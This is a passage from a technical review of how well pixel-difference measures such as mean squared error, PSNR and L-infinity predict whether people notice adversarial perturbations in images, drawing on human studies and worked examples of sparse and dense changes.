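The results for L-infinity show most clearly that these experiments tested different things. L-infinity came last in the laboratory study by Fezza and colleagues, far behind L2. On the measure that Sen and colleagues used, it scored about 14 for each photograph, far better than L2.

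Sen and colleagues designed perturbations that alter from one to all 268,203 values in an image. At the same step size, changing every value gives an L2 length 518 times that of changing one. People's sensitivity varied much less. On the panda image, they noticed a change to every value at 9.5 steps and a change to 96 pixels at 31. L2 therefore gives far too much weight to how many values changed. L-infinity does not depend on that number, which was a smaller error in this experiment. The 3-norm, which gives the number less weight than L2 does, fitted the judgments best in the 2019 analysis.

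Most of the perturbations in the laboratory study were dense, so they differed mainly in strength rather than in the number of values altered, and L2 measures strength well. L-infinity probably did badly because it depends only on the largest change to any single value.

A lower mean square is good evidence that a change is less visible when the same attack is applied to the same picture at two strengths. It is reasonable evidence when the attacks differ but all produce similar dense noise. When the changes differ in pattern, colour or location, the more visible one may have the lower mean square.

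*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) suggests that attacks under the same limit can differ a lot in how visible they are. Ten people each saw 40 adversarial images, ten from each of four methods, all with a largest change of at most 16 steps. The researchers told them that half of the images were altered and asked them to pick the 20 most altered. The participants picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA and about 30% from each of M-Attack and M-Attack-V2.

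These percentages show which methods people find more visible, though with ten participants the ranking is only approximate. They don't measure how often people detect a change, because all 40 images were altered and everyone had to pick exactly 20, so the four figures must average 50% however visible the changes were. The shared limit also doesn't guarantee equal mean squares, so some of the difference between methods may come from the amount of change rather than its pattern.

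PSNR is almost unrelated to human judgment for attacks that don't add noise. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) studied three attacks that alter colours and three that redraw the picture with an image generator. The 346 participants rated single pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The researchers set 0.2 as the largest rating gap between real and adversarial pictures that they would treat as imperceptible, but the gaps ranged from 1.1 to 2.7.

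They then compared the ratings of individual adversarial images with fifteen measures. PSNR had the highest rank correlation with the ratings for only one attack, which recolours large parts of the picture, and that correlation was only 0.149.

The fall from 0.958 to 0.149 is not all due to PSNR. The participants never saw the originals, so they judged whether a picture looked real, whereas PSNR measures how far it is from its original. One of the generator attacks produces what Fazlija and colleagues describe as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. Such an image could look natural and still have a very low PSNR. The researchers also calculated each correlation within a single attack, which narrows the range of values, and they spread about 34,000 ratings over thousands of pictures, so the average for any one picture is noisy. The other fourteen measures were tested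 under the same conditions and mostly did poorly too, with a best result of 0.459 for any measure on any attack.

### Large values for changes people hardly notice

The mean square can also overstate how visible a change is. Rotating a picture by a few degrees or shifting it sideways leaves the scene looking the same, but almost every pixel now shows a different part of it, so the differences between corresponding pixels can be very large wherever there is an edge.

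Sharif and colleagues give two examples from earlier work, in which slight rotations and shifts made a classifier label a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. The altered pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, and their L2 distances from the originals are at least 15.83. That means a PSNR of at most 10.9 dB and a mean squared perturbation about seven times as large as in the experiment where people got only 57% of the labels right. Yet the altered pictures still clearly show a dog and a horse, and neither looks damaged.

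Whether a rotation counts as imperceptible depends on the claim being made. A person who sees only the rotated picture has little reason to suspect a change, but someone who flips between the two versions on a screen will see the animal jump. A high mean squared perturbation can't show that a change is visible in either case, nor can a low one show that a change is invisible.

Changes that follow the whole picture smoothly cause a milder version of the problem. The perturbation of all values in the study by Sen and colleagues makes dark areas lighter and light areas darker, which slightly reduces contrast. People noticed it on the macaw only at 29.5 dB, when its mean square was almost 18 times that of the PGD noise they noticed at 42 dB. A test that rejected everything below 35 dB would reject many invisible versions of this contrast change.

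Subtle colour changes may be another case. *Anti-I2V* (2026) presents perturbations that protect photographs from being turned into fake videos, and it makes some of the changes in Lab, a colour format that separates lightness from colour. The protected pictures have an average PSNR of 32.2 dB, compared with 31.4 to 33.7 dB for other methods. The paper's explanation is that people notice changes in Lab less than one would expect from their PSNR. This is plausible, but the claim comes from the method's own developers, and the comparison uses only computed measures, not viewers' ratings.

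L-infinity can be misleading in this way too, sometimes where the mean square isn't. Sen and colleagues altered a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels in the middle of the cat photograph. InceptionV3 began to classify the cat as a lynx when the change reached 20 steps, but people didn't notice the rectangle until 35. A common L-infinity limit of 8 steps would exclude the 20-step attack, even though viewers wouldn't notice it. Its PSNR is 51.8 dB, which correctly suggests a small change.

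### Whether any threshold has support

The human studies don't support a fixed cut-off for visibility, such as 30 dB (an RMS of about 8 steps). In 2018 Sharif and colleagues could not find evidence in the literature for any L2 limit below which people fail to see a change, so they chose their limit of 6 by experiment. Later work makes a universal limit look less likely. People noticed the FGSM noise on the panda at about 36 dB and the PGD noise on the macaw at 42 dB, although a 30 dB cut-off would count both as invisible. Sen and colleagues doubt that any single limit could be right, because how large a change must be before people notice it depends so much on its direction.

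Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest the same conclusion. They limit how much any value can change, which guarantees a minimum PSNR. The true PSNR can be higher, because many values may change by less than the limit.

| Study | Pictures | Largest change | Minimum PSNR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | Birds | 4 steps | 36.1 dB | Participants spotted most altered pictures |
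| Redgrave and Czajka | Birds | 8 steps | 30.1 dB | They spotted over 80% |
| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack* | Faces | 4 steps | 36.1 dB | Participants did no better than chance |
| *Pushing the Frontier* | Mixed test images | 8 steps | 30.1 dB | Participants flagged 27.4% |
| *Pushing the Frontier* | Mixed test images | 16 steps | 24.0 dB | They flagged 42% |

The bird study is the largest of the three. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people online, showed each of them 50 pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, and asked whether each picture was perturbed. The pictures came in sets of five, one clean and four with limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps. Participants were poor at spotting the weakest changes and good at spotting the strongest. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that 8 steps, a very common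 limit in research, may be too noticeable for a truly successful attack.

Unlike a casual viewer, their participants studied examples of clean and perturbed pictures beforehand and saw the same bird up to five times, which makes grain easier to recognise. Four-fifths of the pictures were perturbed, so a participant who tended to answer "perturbed" would also get a high detection rate. The rate should therefore be compared with the share of clean pictures that people wrongly called perturbed, which Redgrave and Czajka plot in the same chart.

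The face study, *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), reached the opposite result at the same limit of 4 steps. It describes perturbations that stop image generators from learning a person's appearance from a few photographs. Volunteers who tried to identify the perturbed picture did no better than guessing. The two studies used different pictures, attacks and instructions, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement. A limit of 4 steps, or a PSNR of at least 36.1 dB, is not enough to predict whether people will see a change.

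The results differ even more at 8 steps. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, the participants who judged pictures one at a time, half of them clean, flagged only 27.4% of the altered ones, compared with more than 80% in the bird study. They also misjudged more of the clean pictures at 8 steps than at 16, which suggests they found the weaker changes hard to distinguish from no change.

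The form of the question affects these percentages as well. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared clean pictures with versions that contained a small altered patch. They could answer that the left picture, the right picture, both or neither looked adversarial. They correctly identified 4.2% of the patches made by one method and 94.5% of those made by another. If they had been forced to choose left or right, guessing would have been correct about 50% of the time. Changes identified 4.2% of the time in this format can therefore be as hard to see as changes identified 50% of the time in a forced choice.

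Even a much stricter cut-off can admit visible changes. Redgrave and Czajka found that people almost always missed changes of at most one step, which have a PSNR of at least 48.1 dB. But a typical participant in the study by Sen and colleagues noticed 96 scattered pixels on the panda at 48.0 dB. The procedures differed, and stepping back and forth from the original makes a change easier to see. Still, 48 dB is good evidence that a change is hard to see only if the perturbation is known to be dense.

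*RAID* (2025), a collection of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports two image-similarity measures and treats good scores as evidence only of lower measured distortion. It does not call its images imperceptible, even at the lowest limit of 8 steps. A low mean squared perturbation can be described the same way, as lower measured distortion rather than imperceptibility.

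Sharif and colleagues consider setting a separate limit for each picture, which would at least allow for the difference between a clear sky and gravel. Doing that for thousands of pictures would require a reliable automatic method, and they point out that without one, people may have to check every picture.

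## Why the average misses changes confined to a few pixels

A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 values. If an attack changes only 147 of them, the mean squared perturbation is still the total squared change divided by 150,528, so the unchanged values bring the average down. A few dozen pixels can go from black to white and produce the same low average as faint grain over the whole picture.

### How unchanged values dilute the average

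Suppose k of the n values change. The rest have a change of zero and add nothing to the sum of squares, so

MSE = (k/n) × MSEₖ

Here MSEₖ is the mean squared change among the k altered values only. Taking square roots gives the matching relation for the RMS:

RMS = √(k/n) × RMSₖ

If 1% of the values change, the mean square over the whole picture is a hundredth of the mean square among the altered values, and the RMS is a tenth of the RMS among those values. PSNR is 20 dB higher than if every value had changed that much.

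The mean squared perturbation is the fraction of values changed multiplied by the mean square of those changes, and neither factor can be recovered from the product alone. A mean square of 0.0001, or 40 dB, could mean that every value moved by 2.55 steps out of 255, that 1% of the values moved by 25.5 steps, or that one value in 10,000 moved from one end of the range to the other.

The mean square does put limits on the largest single change:

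RMS ≤ L∞ ≤ √n × RMS

The left inequality holds because no squared change exceeds L∞², so their average can't either. Its two sides are equal when every value changes by the same amount. The right inequality holds because n × MSE is the sum of all the squared changes, including the largest, L∞². Its two sides are equal when only one value changes.

For a 224 by 224 colour picture, √n is about 388, so one value can change by the full range while the RMS is only 0.0026, or two-thirds of a step. The PSNR is then 51.8 dB. If a whole pixel goes from black to white, three values change and the PSNR is 47.0 dB. The gap between the limits widens with the size of the picture, since √n is about 55 for a 32 by 32 colour picture and about 1,774 for a 1024 by 1024 one. The same low RMS therefore rules out less in a larger picture.

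Knowing how many values changed narrows the range, because the largest change can't be smaller than the RMS among the altered values:

L∞ ≥ √(n/k) × RMS

For example, if a paper reports an RMS change of 0.01 for an attack that alters 1% of the values, at least one value must have changed by 0.1 or more, equivalent to at least 25.5 steps on the 0–255 scale.

A single value can change by no more than the full range, 0 to 255, but this limit holds only if the altered picture is a valid file. Clipping values to that range makes little difference to most dense perturbations, but it can change sparse ones substantially. In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) tested a method that fooled the classifier VGG-16 almost every time by altering 0.037% of the pixels on average. Some of the new values fell outside the range, and clipping them reduced the success rate to 13%. A mean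 square computed before clipping would have been based on values that an ordinary image file can't store.

### Very different changes at 30.1 dB

The following changes all have a mean square of about 0.00098 and a PSNR of 30.1 dB:

| Colour picture | Change | Values changed | Largest change | Mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 by 224 | Every value moves by 8 steps | 150,528 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
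| 224 by 224 | A 7 by 7 black square turns white | 147 | 1 | 0.00098 |
| 32 by 32 | One black pixel turns white | 3 | 1 | 0.00098 |
| 1024 by 1024 | A 32 by 32 black square turns white | 3,072 | 1 | 0.00098 |

The squares and the single pixel each cover 1/1,024 of their picture, so their mean squares are identical. A black square that turns white gives 30.1 dB at any resolution if its side is 1/32 of the picture's side. Enlarging the 32 by 32 picture by a factor of seven in each direction, by repeating each pixel, turns the single white pixel into the 7 by 7 square.

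On a desktop monitor with about four pixels per millimetre, the 7 by 7 square is a little under 2 mm wide and the 32 by 32 square about 8 mm. A white square of either size is hard to miss in a black area. It is much less certain that viewers will notice changes of up to 8 steps spread over the picture, and the human studies disagree on whether they do.

The squares are constructed examples, chosen to make the contrast as stark as possible. In a mid-grey area, a pixel value can change by only about half the range, so a white square would need to be 14 by 14 pixels to reach the same mean square in a 224 by 224 picture, and it would still be easy to see against the grey.

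### Why an abrupt change stands out

The white square is obvious because brightness jumps at its edge. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, points out that people can't judge the exact intensity of a pixel, because human vision works by relative difference and contrast. The mean square uses only the difference between each pixel's new and old values, so it doesn't measure how much a pixel contrasts with its neighbours.

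If four neighbouring grey pixels are all at 0.5, raising one of them to 0.7 gives a mean square of 0.2² / 4, or 0.01. Raising all four to 0.6 also gives 0.01. Only the first change creates a difference among the four, leaving one pixel 0.2 brighter than the other three.

The mean square stays the same if the clean and adversarial images are swapped, because the square of x′ − x equals the square of x − x′. Adding a white dot to a picture of a plain grey wall therefore gives the same mean square as removing that dot, and the same L2 length and largest change. But a viewer who sees only the adversarial image could notice the added dot, and would have nothing odd to notice if the dot had been removed.

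Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021) explain in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* that if an attack limits only the number of pixels it alters, those pixels can differ sharply in brightness or colour from the ones around them, which makes them easy to see. More recent sparse attacks, including theirs, therefore also limit how much each pixel value can change.

### Squaring helps, but not enough

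The mean square does respond to concentration, because squaring gives large changes extra weight. The absolute changes in the 7 by 7 square add up to 147. If an attack spread the same total evenly over all 150,528 values, each would move by about a quarter of a step and the PSNR would be 60.2 dB. Concentrating that total in the square makes the mean squared change 1,024 times as large.

Replacing the mean square with the mean absolute difference, which averages the changes without squaring them, would make changes confined to a few pixels even harder to detect. The mean absolute difference is 0.00098 whether the total change of 147 is concentrated in one white square or spread invisibly across the whole picture. It is also about 32 times lower for the square than for the dense 8-step change, whereas the mean square is equal for both.

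The experiment by Sen and colleagues shows the same thing with real viewers. When a typical participant first noticed the 96 scattered pixels on the panda, the absolute changes added up to 8,928 steps. For the dense FGSM noise, they added up to 1,068,581 steps, about 120 times as many. The RMS differed only about fourfold, so it is the less misleading measure of visibility here.

Higher powers would give large changes still more weight, but the limiting case, L-infinity, ignores how many pixels change. A footnote in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) points out that L-infinity assigns the same size to a change in one corner pixel and an equal change across the entire image, although people don't see the two as equally large.

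The mean square can miss a change confined to a few pixels because it averages that change with all the unchanged pixels. Cropping the 224 by 224 picture to the 32 by 32 pixels around the white square leaves the square exactly as it was, but lowers the PSNR from 30.1 to 13.2 dB because the average includes fewer unchanged pixels. Adding an unchanged border that doubles the picture's height and width raises the PSNR by 6 dB without making the square any harder to see.

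How much this matters depends on which changes the attack is allowed to make. An L2 limit of 12.2 on a 224 by 224 picture permits both the dense 8-step change and the white square, whose L2 length is 12.1. An L-infinity limit of 8 steps rules out the square, and any local change it permits is faint. The average can still mislead under that limit, as it does for the faint central square that people noticed on the panda. But the worst cases come from attacks that keep the change local without limiting its strength.

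### Stray pixels in published attacks

Several attacks change only a few pixels, and researchers have often expected nobody to see the change because so few pixels are affected. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) lists sparsity among the properties that researchers often want in an imperceptible perturbation.

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) report the best-known case in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*. They altered one pixel in each 32 by 32 test picture from one version of CIFAR-10, which changed the label for between 64% and 73% of the pictures, depending on which of three networks they attacked. They succeeded on 16% of photographs of 227 by 227 pixels. They argue that no earlier method could guarantee a completely imperceptible change, and that altering as few pixels as possible addresses this directly. They therefore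 measure the strength of an attack by the number of pixels it alters, and they don't limit how much a pixel's value can change.

Counting the changed pixels is a fair response to earlier attacks that altered many of them. Su and colleagues show one that changed about 4% of the pixels, and they say such a change can be obvious. But the count ignores how much each pixel changes.

PSNR doesn't show how large a one-pixel change is unless the reader corrects for the number of pixels in the picture. A one-pixel change can never have a PSNR below 30.1 dB in a 32 by 32 picture or below 47.1 dB in a 227 by 227 one, however much the pixel changes. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, cover 32 studies and describe the one-pixel attack as misleading classifiers without a perceptible change. They also list PSNR among the figures that good evaluations report.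 For these attacks, PSNR depends largely on the size of the picture, and it is useful only when the reader knows that exactly one pixel changed. A PSNR of 36.1 dB in a 32 by 32 picture then means that the pixel's three values changed by an RMS of half the range, which few people would call small.

Tran and colleagues provide the closest comparison of sparse and dense changes with nearly the same mean square. They ran two versions of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, on CIFAR-10 pictures. One version limited the total absolute change and tended to produce sparse perturbations, while the other limited the largest change and produced dense ones. The average PSNR was 31.0 dB for the sparse version and 30.8 dB for the dense one, so the sparse changes were slightly smaller by this measure. Yet Tran and colleagues describe the sparse ones as rather obvious to the naked eye, with "weird pixels"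 scattered across the picture.

Their examples include a horse with a single red pixel on its hindquarters and a cat with three strange pixels. The horse's back legs have also faded and the cat has a ring around its nose, so stray pixels aren't the only visible changes. Tran and colleagues judged the pictures themselves and were promoting a rival attack, so their judgment is weaker evidence than a test with viewers. Still, the mean absolute difference would have been even more misleading here. The limits on the two attacks imply an average of at most 0.0039 for the sparse changes and about 0.028 for the dense ones, which makes the more visible changes look seven times smaller.

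Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) make a similar comparison with patches in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*. They scaled the perturbations from three attacks, one of them a patch attack, to the same L2 length, and so to the same mean square. They report that the patch tended to be easier to see than the other two perturbations. This too is the researchers' own judgment of a few examples, but it illustrates the problem directly because the mean squares were equal.

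An attack by Modas and colleagues changed about 0.21% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, or roughly 105 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture. They describe the sparsest changes as imperceptible or easy to ignore, but found that the noise became more visible as the attack altered more pixels, and in some cases was far from imperceptible. If all 105 pixels went from black to white, the PSNR would be 26.8 dB. If each value could change by at most 25 steps, the PSNR would be at least 46.9 dB. Allowing changes of more than about 25 steps hardly reduced the number of pixels the attack needed, so much of the visible noise in such attacks may be avoidable.

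The word "imperceptible" still appears in the titles of papers on sparse attacks. *XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) alters about 1.76% of the pixels in a 224 by 224 picture, or nearly 900 pixels, all along two thin lines that form an X. The paper used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to score how natural the pictures looked on a 4-point scale. The clean pictures scored 3.65 and the altered ones between 2.71 and 2.89. Three attacks that imitate light and shadow scored 2.32 or less, so the X may well be the least conspicuous of the four. A language model's score is no substitute for a test with people, but a drop of 0.76 to 0.94 points hardly supports the claim that the change is invisible.

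Hu and colleagues also report a "perturbation magnitude" of 0.154. This can't be the average absolute change over the whole picture, because changing 1.76% of the pixels can't produce an average above 0.0176. If it is the average absolute change within the X, the altered values moved by about 39 steps on average. The dilution formula then gives a PSNR of at most 33.8 dB. A reader who saw only that figure would picture a faint change of about 5 steps everywhere.

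### When a sparse change is hard to see

Some sparse changes do escape notice. In the study by Sen and colleagues, participants often did not see a change to the red value of a single pixel. The change could be as large as 128 steps, half the range, which gives a PSNR of 60.3 dB. The low mean square is consistent with this result, but the change is hard to see because one pixel is tiny and only its red value moved.

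On the panda, people noticed scattered dots at about half the step size when all three colours changed instead of red alone, even though there were a third as many dots. This is probably because changing all three colours together alters a pixel's brightness more than changing red alone. The mean square weights red, green and blue values equally.

Whether an altered pixel can be seen also depends on how large it appears on the screen. Su and colleagues circle the altered pixels in their 227 by 227 photographs in red, presumably because readers would otherwise have trouble finding them. One pixel covers about 50 times as large a share of a 32 by 32 picture as it does of these photographs. People also tend to enlarge such small pictures to view them, which turns each pixel into a visible block.

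Tran and colleagues also found sparse but intense changes much less visible in ImageNet photographs than in CIFAR-10 pictures. Resolution may not be the only reason, because they also halved the total change the attack could make, from the equivalent of turning four pixels from black to white in a CIFAR-10 picture to two in an ImageNet photograph. The average PSNR of the sparse changes rose from 31.0 dB in CIFAR-10 to 47.3 dB in ImageNet, so in this comparison the mean square is consistent with the researchers' impression.

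A viewer may also see a stray pixel and think nothing of it. Modas and colleagues call a one-pixel change easy to ignore, which is a weaker claim than saying people can't see it. Whether a stray pixel looks suspicious depends on what the viewer expects. The version of CIFAR-10 on which Su and colleagues had the most success contains pictures that its makers had already altered, some by adding a few random bad pixels. Someone who saw an odd dot in that collection would have a ready explanation for it, while someone who saw one in a professional photograph would not.

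### Averaging again over a test set

Papers usually average the mean square over hundreds or thousands of pictures, which dilutes the effect of a few changed pixels a second time.

Suppose an attack alters 1,000 pictures of the same size. In 990 of them the PSNR is 40 dB, a mean square of 0.0001. In the other ten it is 20 dB, a mean square of 0.01. The average mean square is

(990 × 0.0001 + 10 × 0.01) / 1,000 = 0.000199

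which is equivalent to 37.0 dB. A reader would picture changes with an RMS of about 3.6 steps, but none of the pictures has that. Most have an RMS of 2.55 steps, and ten have one of 25.5. Those ten account for half of the total squared change.

Averaging the PSNR values makes the ten pictures even harder to notice, because the logarithm compresses large mean squares. The average PSNR is 39.8 dB, barely below the figure for the other 990. The median is exactly 40 dB and would not change even if the ten pictures were replaced by solid noise. A paper that reports only "average PSNR" may have averaged the PSNR values or converted the average mean square to PSNR, and here the two results differ by 2.8 dB.

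Both dilutions can affect the same result. If ten of the 1,000 pictures contain the 7 by 7 white square and the rest change by exactly one step in every value, the average mean square is equivalent to 46.0 dB. That is higher than the figure for a uniform change of 1.3 steps throughout the test set, even though the white square is obvious in ten pictures.

Averages of pixel counts need the same care. The 0.21% of pixels that Modas and colleagues report altering in ImageNet images is the mean of four medians, one for each network they attacked, ranging from 0.14% to 0.29%. For each network, about half of the successful attacks altered at least the median share of pixels, and Modas and colleagues say people are more likely to see the noise when more pixels are altered.

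## Pixel statistics that reveal concentrated changes

The pixel differences used to calculate the mean squared perturbation also show where the image changed. With a few extra lines of code, they yield five statistics that capture much of what the average leaves out: the largest change, the share of pixels changed, a high percentile of the changes, the ratio of the largest change to the RMS, and the highest mean square in any small window. Researchers routinely use the largest change (L-infinity) and the number of changed pixels (L0). The other three have no established use for judging adversarial images, so the versions here are illustrations without accepted thresholds.

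### Five checks to run beside the mean square

The largest change, L-infinity, shows whether any value changed a lot. It doesn't show how many values changed, and it matched viewers' ratings of dense noise poorly.

The share of pixels changed separates dense perturbations from sparse ones:

share = (pixels with a change in any colour channel) / (all pixels)

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) counts colour pixels this way, so a pixel counts once whether one or all three of its values change. The share ignores the size of each change, so faint noise of one step in every value gives 100%. Counting only changes above a stated size, such as two steps, helps a little.

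For each pixel, the sparse attack by Croce and Hein tries only the eight colours in which every channel is 0 or 1. In their example photograph, it changed 0.04% of the pixels, and they describe the result as clearly visible. Another version of their attack changed 2.7% of the pixels but kept to textured areas, and they call that result imperceivable. Ranking the two by the share of pixels changed would therefore get their visibility backwards, at least in the researchers' own judgment of one picture.

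They also show a third version, which again changed 2.7% of the pixels but limited the change to every value equally, whatever the surroundings. They call the changes clearly visible. If the limit was 0.05, as in their other photographs, the PSNR was at least 41.7 dB.

A high percentile shows whether the largest change is an isolated extreme:

Q₉₉ = the smallest t such that at least 99% of the values changed by t or less

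If the largest change is 1 and the 99th percentile is 0.03, a few values changed far more than the rest. But the 99th percentile doesn't reflect the size of the top 1% of changes, which is where a sparse attack's large changes fall. It also can't exceed ten times the RMS, because otherwise the top 1% of the squared changes would add up to more than the total.

The ratio of the largest change to the RMS measures how concentrated a perturbation is:

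R = L∞ / RMS

Engineers call this ratio the crest factor in electrical and audio signals. It ranges from 1, when every value changes by the same amount, to √n, when only one value changes. If the ratio is R, at least 1/R² of the values changed. A ratio of 2 therefore means that at least a quarter of them changed, which rules out a change confined to a few pixels. A high ratio is harder to interpret because the ratio doesn't depend on the size of the change. Changing one value by one step in a 224 by 224 colour picture gives a ratio of 388, the highest possible for that picture, but nobody would see the change.

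The highest mean square in a small window looks for the worst-affected part of the picture:

MSE₈ = the largest value, over all 8 by 8 windows, of the mean squared change inside the window

The window should slide one pixel at a time. On a fixed grid, the 7 by 7 white square could fall across four windows, and the highest mean square in any window would drop from 0.77 to 0.25. The window size is a compromise between the whole picture, which gives the ordinary mean square, and a single pixel, which gives roughly the square of the largest change.

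The three perturbations below have the same mean square but give very different results on these checks:

| Statistic | Every value moves by 8 steps, 224 by 224 | 7 by 7 square turns white, 224 by 224 | One pixel turns white, 32 by 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.00098 | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
| Largest change | 0.031 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of pixels changed | 100% | 0.098% | 0.098% |
| 99th percentile | 0.031 | 0 | 0 |
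| Largest change / RMS | 1 | 32 | 32 |
| Highest MSE in an 8 by 8 window | 0.00098 | 0.77 | 0.016 |

The percentile is misleading on its own because it is lowest for the two most conspicuous changes. Each alters slightly less than 0.1% of the values, so even the 99.9th percentile is zero for both, while the 99.95th is 1. Computing the percentile over only the changed values avoids this problem, but then altering one value in a million can produce an alarmingly high percentile.

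Only the windowed statistic differs between the square and the single pixel, and it is 49 times lower for the pixel, even though a single changed pixel can be easy to see. *Smooth adversarial examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2020) calls the one-pixel attack arguably one of the most visible attacks. A 3 by 3 window would raise the pixel's value from 0.016 to 0.11, but it would also raise the values for harmless specks.

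The checks also miss different things in the experiment by Sen and colleagues. When people noticed the 96 scattered pixels on the panda, the ratio was about 31, a clear warning. But an 8 by 8 window containing one of those pixels had a mean square of only 0.00023, about a quarter of the figure for the dense 8-step change. People noticed the large central square at 6 steps, when it covered 11% of the pixels and had a ratio of 3 and a highest window mean square of 0.00055. None of those figures looks worrying. If people noticed the square by its outline, as the researchers suspect, none of the five checks could have caught it, because none of them detects outlines.

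### Contrast masking

These checks also ignore the clean picture, apart from subtracting it. In *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018) changed ten pixels by the same amount in two copies of a photograph, on a cluttered desk in one copy and on a black bag on the floor in the other. The mean square, the largest change, the share of pixels and the ratio are the same for both. They report that the change on the desk is hard to detect but that people with normal eyesight can notice the one on the bag.

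Their explanation is contrast masking, in which texture hides changes. A pixel made 8 steps brighter is easier to see in a clear sky, where it may be the only difference nearby, than in gravel, where there are already many larger differences.

An experiment with viewers also supports this general principle. In *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers*, participants had to tell an original photograph from a version with a distorted circular patch. Their sensitivity to the distortion depended on what that part of the picture contained. The patches replaced part of the scene with artificial texture and appeared six degrees from where people were looking, so the experiment does not provide a threshold for pixel noise.

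Even a small change can be visible in a flat area of a picture. Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, describes a method related to watermarking that alters a picture so that a search engine can more easily find edited copies of it. The method calculates the change much as an adversarial attack does. Fernandez altered a photograph in two ways, once with the change to every value limited to 4/255 and once with the strength of the change depending on the picture's texture. The first change was visible, especially in the sea and sky, although the PSNR was at least 36.1 dB. The second was much less perceptible, even though its largest change to any value was much greater.

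That comparison uses only one photograph, which the author judged by eye. Across 10,000 pictures, the texture-guided changes had an average PSNR of 43.8 dB and an average largest change of 14.5, presumably on a 255-step scale. A rule that rejected any change above 8 steps would therefore reject most of these pictures but accept the version with visible changes in the sky.

### Weighting a change by its surroundings

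The obvious remedy is to divide each change by the amount of variation around it. Luo and colleagues take the standard deviation of the clean values in a small neighbourhood, usually the pixel and its eight neighbours. They call the inverse of this the perturbation sensitivity:

SD(xᵢ) = √[ Σ (xₖ − μ)² / 9 ]

Sen(xᵢ) = 1 / SD(xᵢ)

D = Σ |δᵢ| × Sen(xᵢ)

Here μ is the average of the nine values, the first sum is over those nine, and the second is over the whole image. The published formula for D has δᵢ without the absolute value, but the text says to use the magnitude of the change. With signed changes, an increase in one pixel could cancel a decrease in another.

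Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, include the same quantity among their 23 measures as the Perturbation Sensitivity Distance, or PSD. They calculate D for each adversarial image that fools the model and average over the m successful images:

PSD = (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₘ) / m

A lower PSD is supposed to mean a less visible change.

Croce and Hein measure variation along rows and columns separately. For each colour value, they take the standard deviation of the value and its two horizontal neighbours, σˣ, and the standard deviation of the value and its two vertical neighbours, σʸ. They keep the smaller one and take its square root:

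σᵢ = √min(σᵢˣ, σᵢʸ)

In a colour picture, their attack can change a value xᵢ by at most κσᵢxᵢ, where κ sets the overall strength. All three values of a pixel move by the same multiple of σᵢxᵢ, so the attack mostly changes brightness rather than colour. They designed this map to limit an attack, but it can also be used to measure a change, since dividing |δᵢ| by σᵢxᵢ gives the smallest κ that would have allowed it.

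Suppose the middle pixel of each of these two neighbourhoods becomes 8 steps brighter. All three colour channels have the same values.

| | Flat, like a clear sky | Textured, like gravel |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 181, 179, 180 | 220, 140, 180 |
| Middle row | 179, 180, 181 | 140, 180, 220 |
| Bottom row | 180, 181, 179 | 180, 220, 140 |
| Standard deviation | 0.82 steps | 32.7 steps |
| Squared change, 0 to 1 scale | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
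| Sensitivity (Luo), 0 to 1 scale | 312 | 7.8 |
| Change × sensitivity | 9.8 | 0.24 |
| Smallest κ that allows it (Croce and Hein) | 0.79 | 0.12 |

The squared change is identical in the two places. Luo's measure is 40 times higher for the change in the flat area, but Croce and Hein's is only about 6 times higher, because of the square root. Neither formula was fitted to viewers' judgments, so we can't tell from the papers which factor is more accurate. With κ at 0.4, the value Croce and Hein used for CIFAR-10, the limits are 4.1 steps in the flat area and 25.8 in the textured one. A change of 4 steps in the flat area would be just within the limit, although Fernandez could see changes of that size in a sky.

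Weighting also distinguishes adding a bright dot to a picture of a plain wall from removing the same dot, which the mean square can't do. The sensitivity comes from the clean picture, so a dot added to a flat area scores very high. A removed dot scores only 3.2, however bright it was, because it was part of the local variation in that picture.

### Problems with the published scores

Luo's formula divides by the standard deviation of a pixel's neighbourhood, which is zero when the neighbourhood is perfectly flat. Such neighbourhoods are common, for example in overexposed skies and the black backgrounds of MNIST digits. Luo and colleagues nevertheless report finite average scores on MNIST for attacks that change the background, so they probably added a small constant or left some pixels out, though they don't mention doing either. Anyone who reports this measure should state the smallest standard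 deviation allowed. For 8-bit files, one step (1/255) is a natural choice.

The score is also a sum, so it grows with the size of the picture. Luo and colleagues suggest that a distance below 70 would not attract much attention. They say they determined this empirically but do not describe a test. They worked with pictures of 28 by 28 and 32 by 32 pixels. A 224 by 224 picture has 49 times as many pixels as a 32 by 32 one, so the same noise per pixel in similar texture would give a score 49 times as high.

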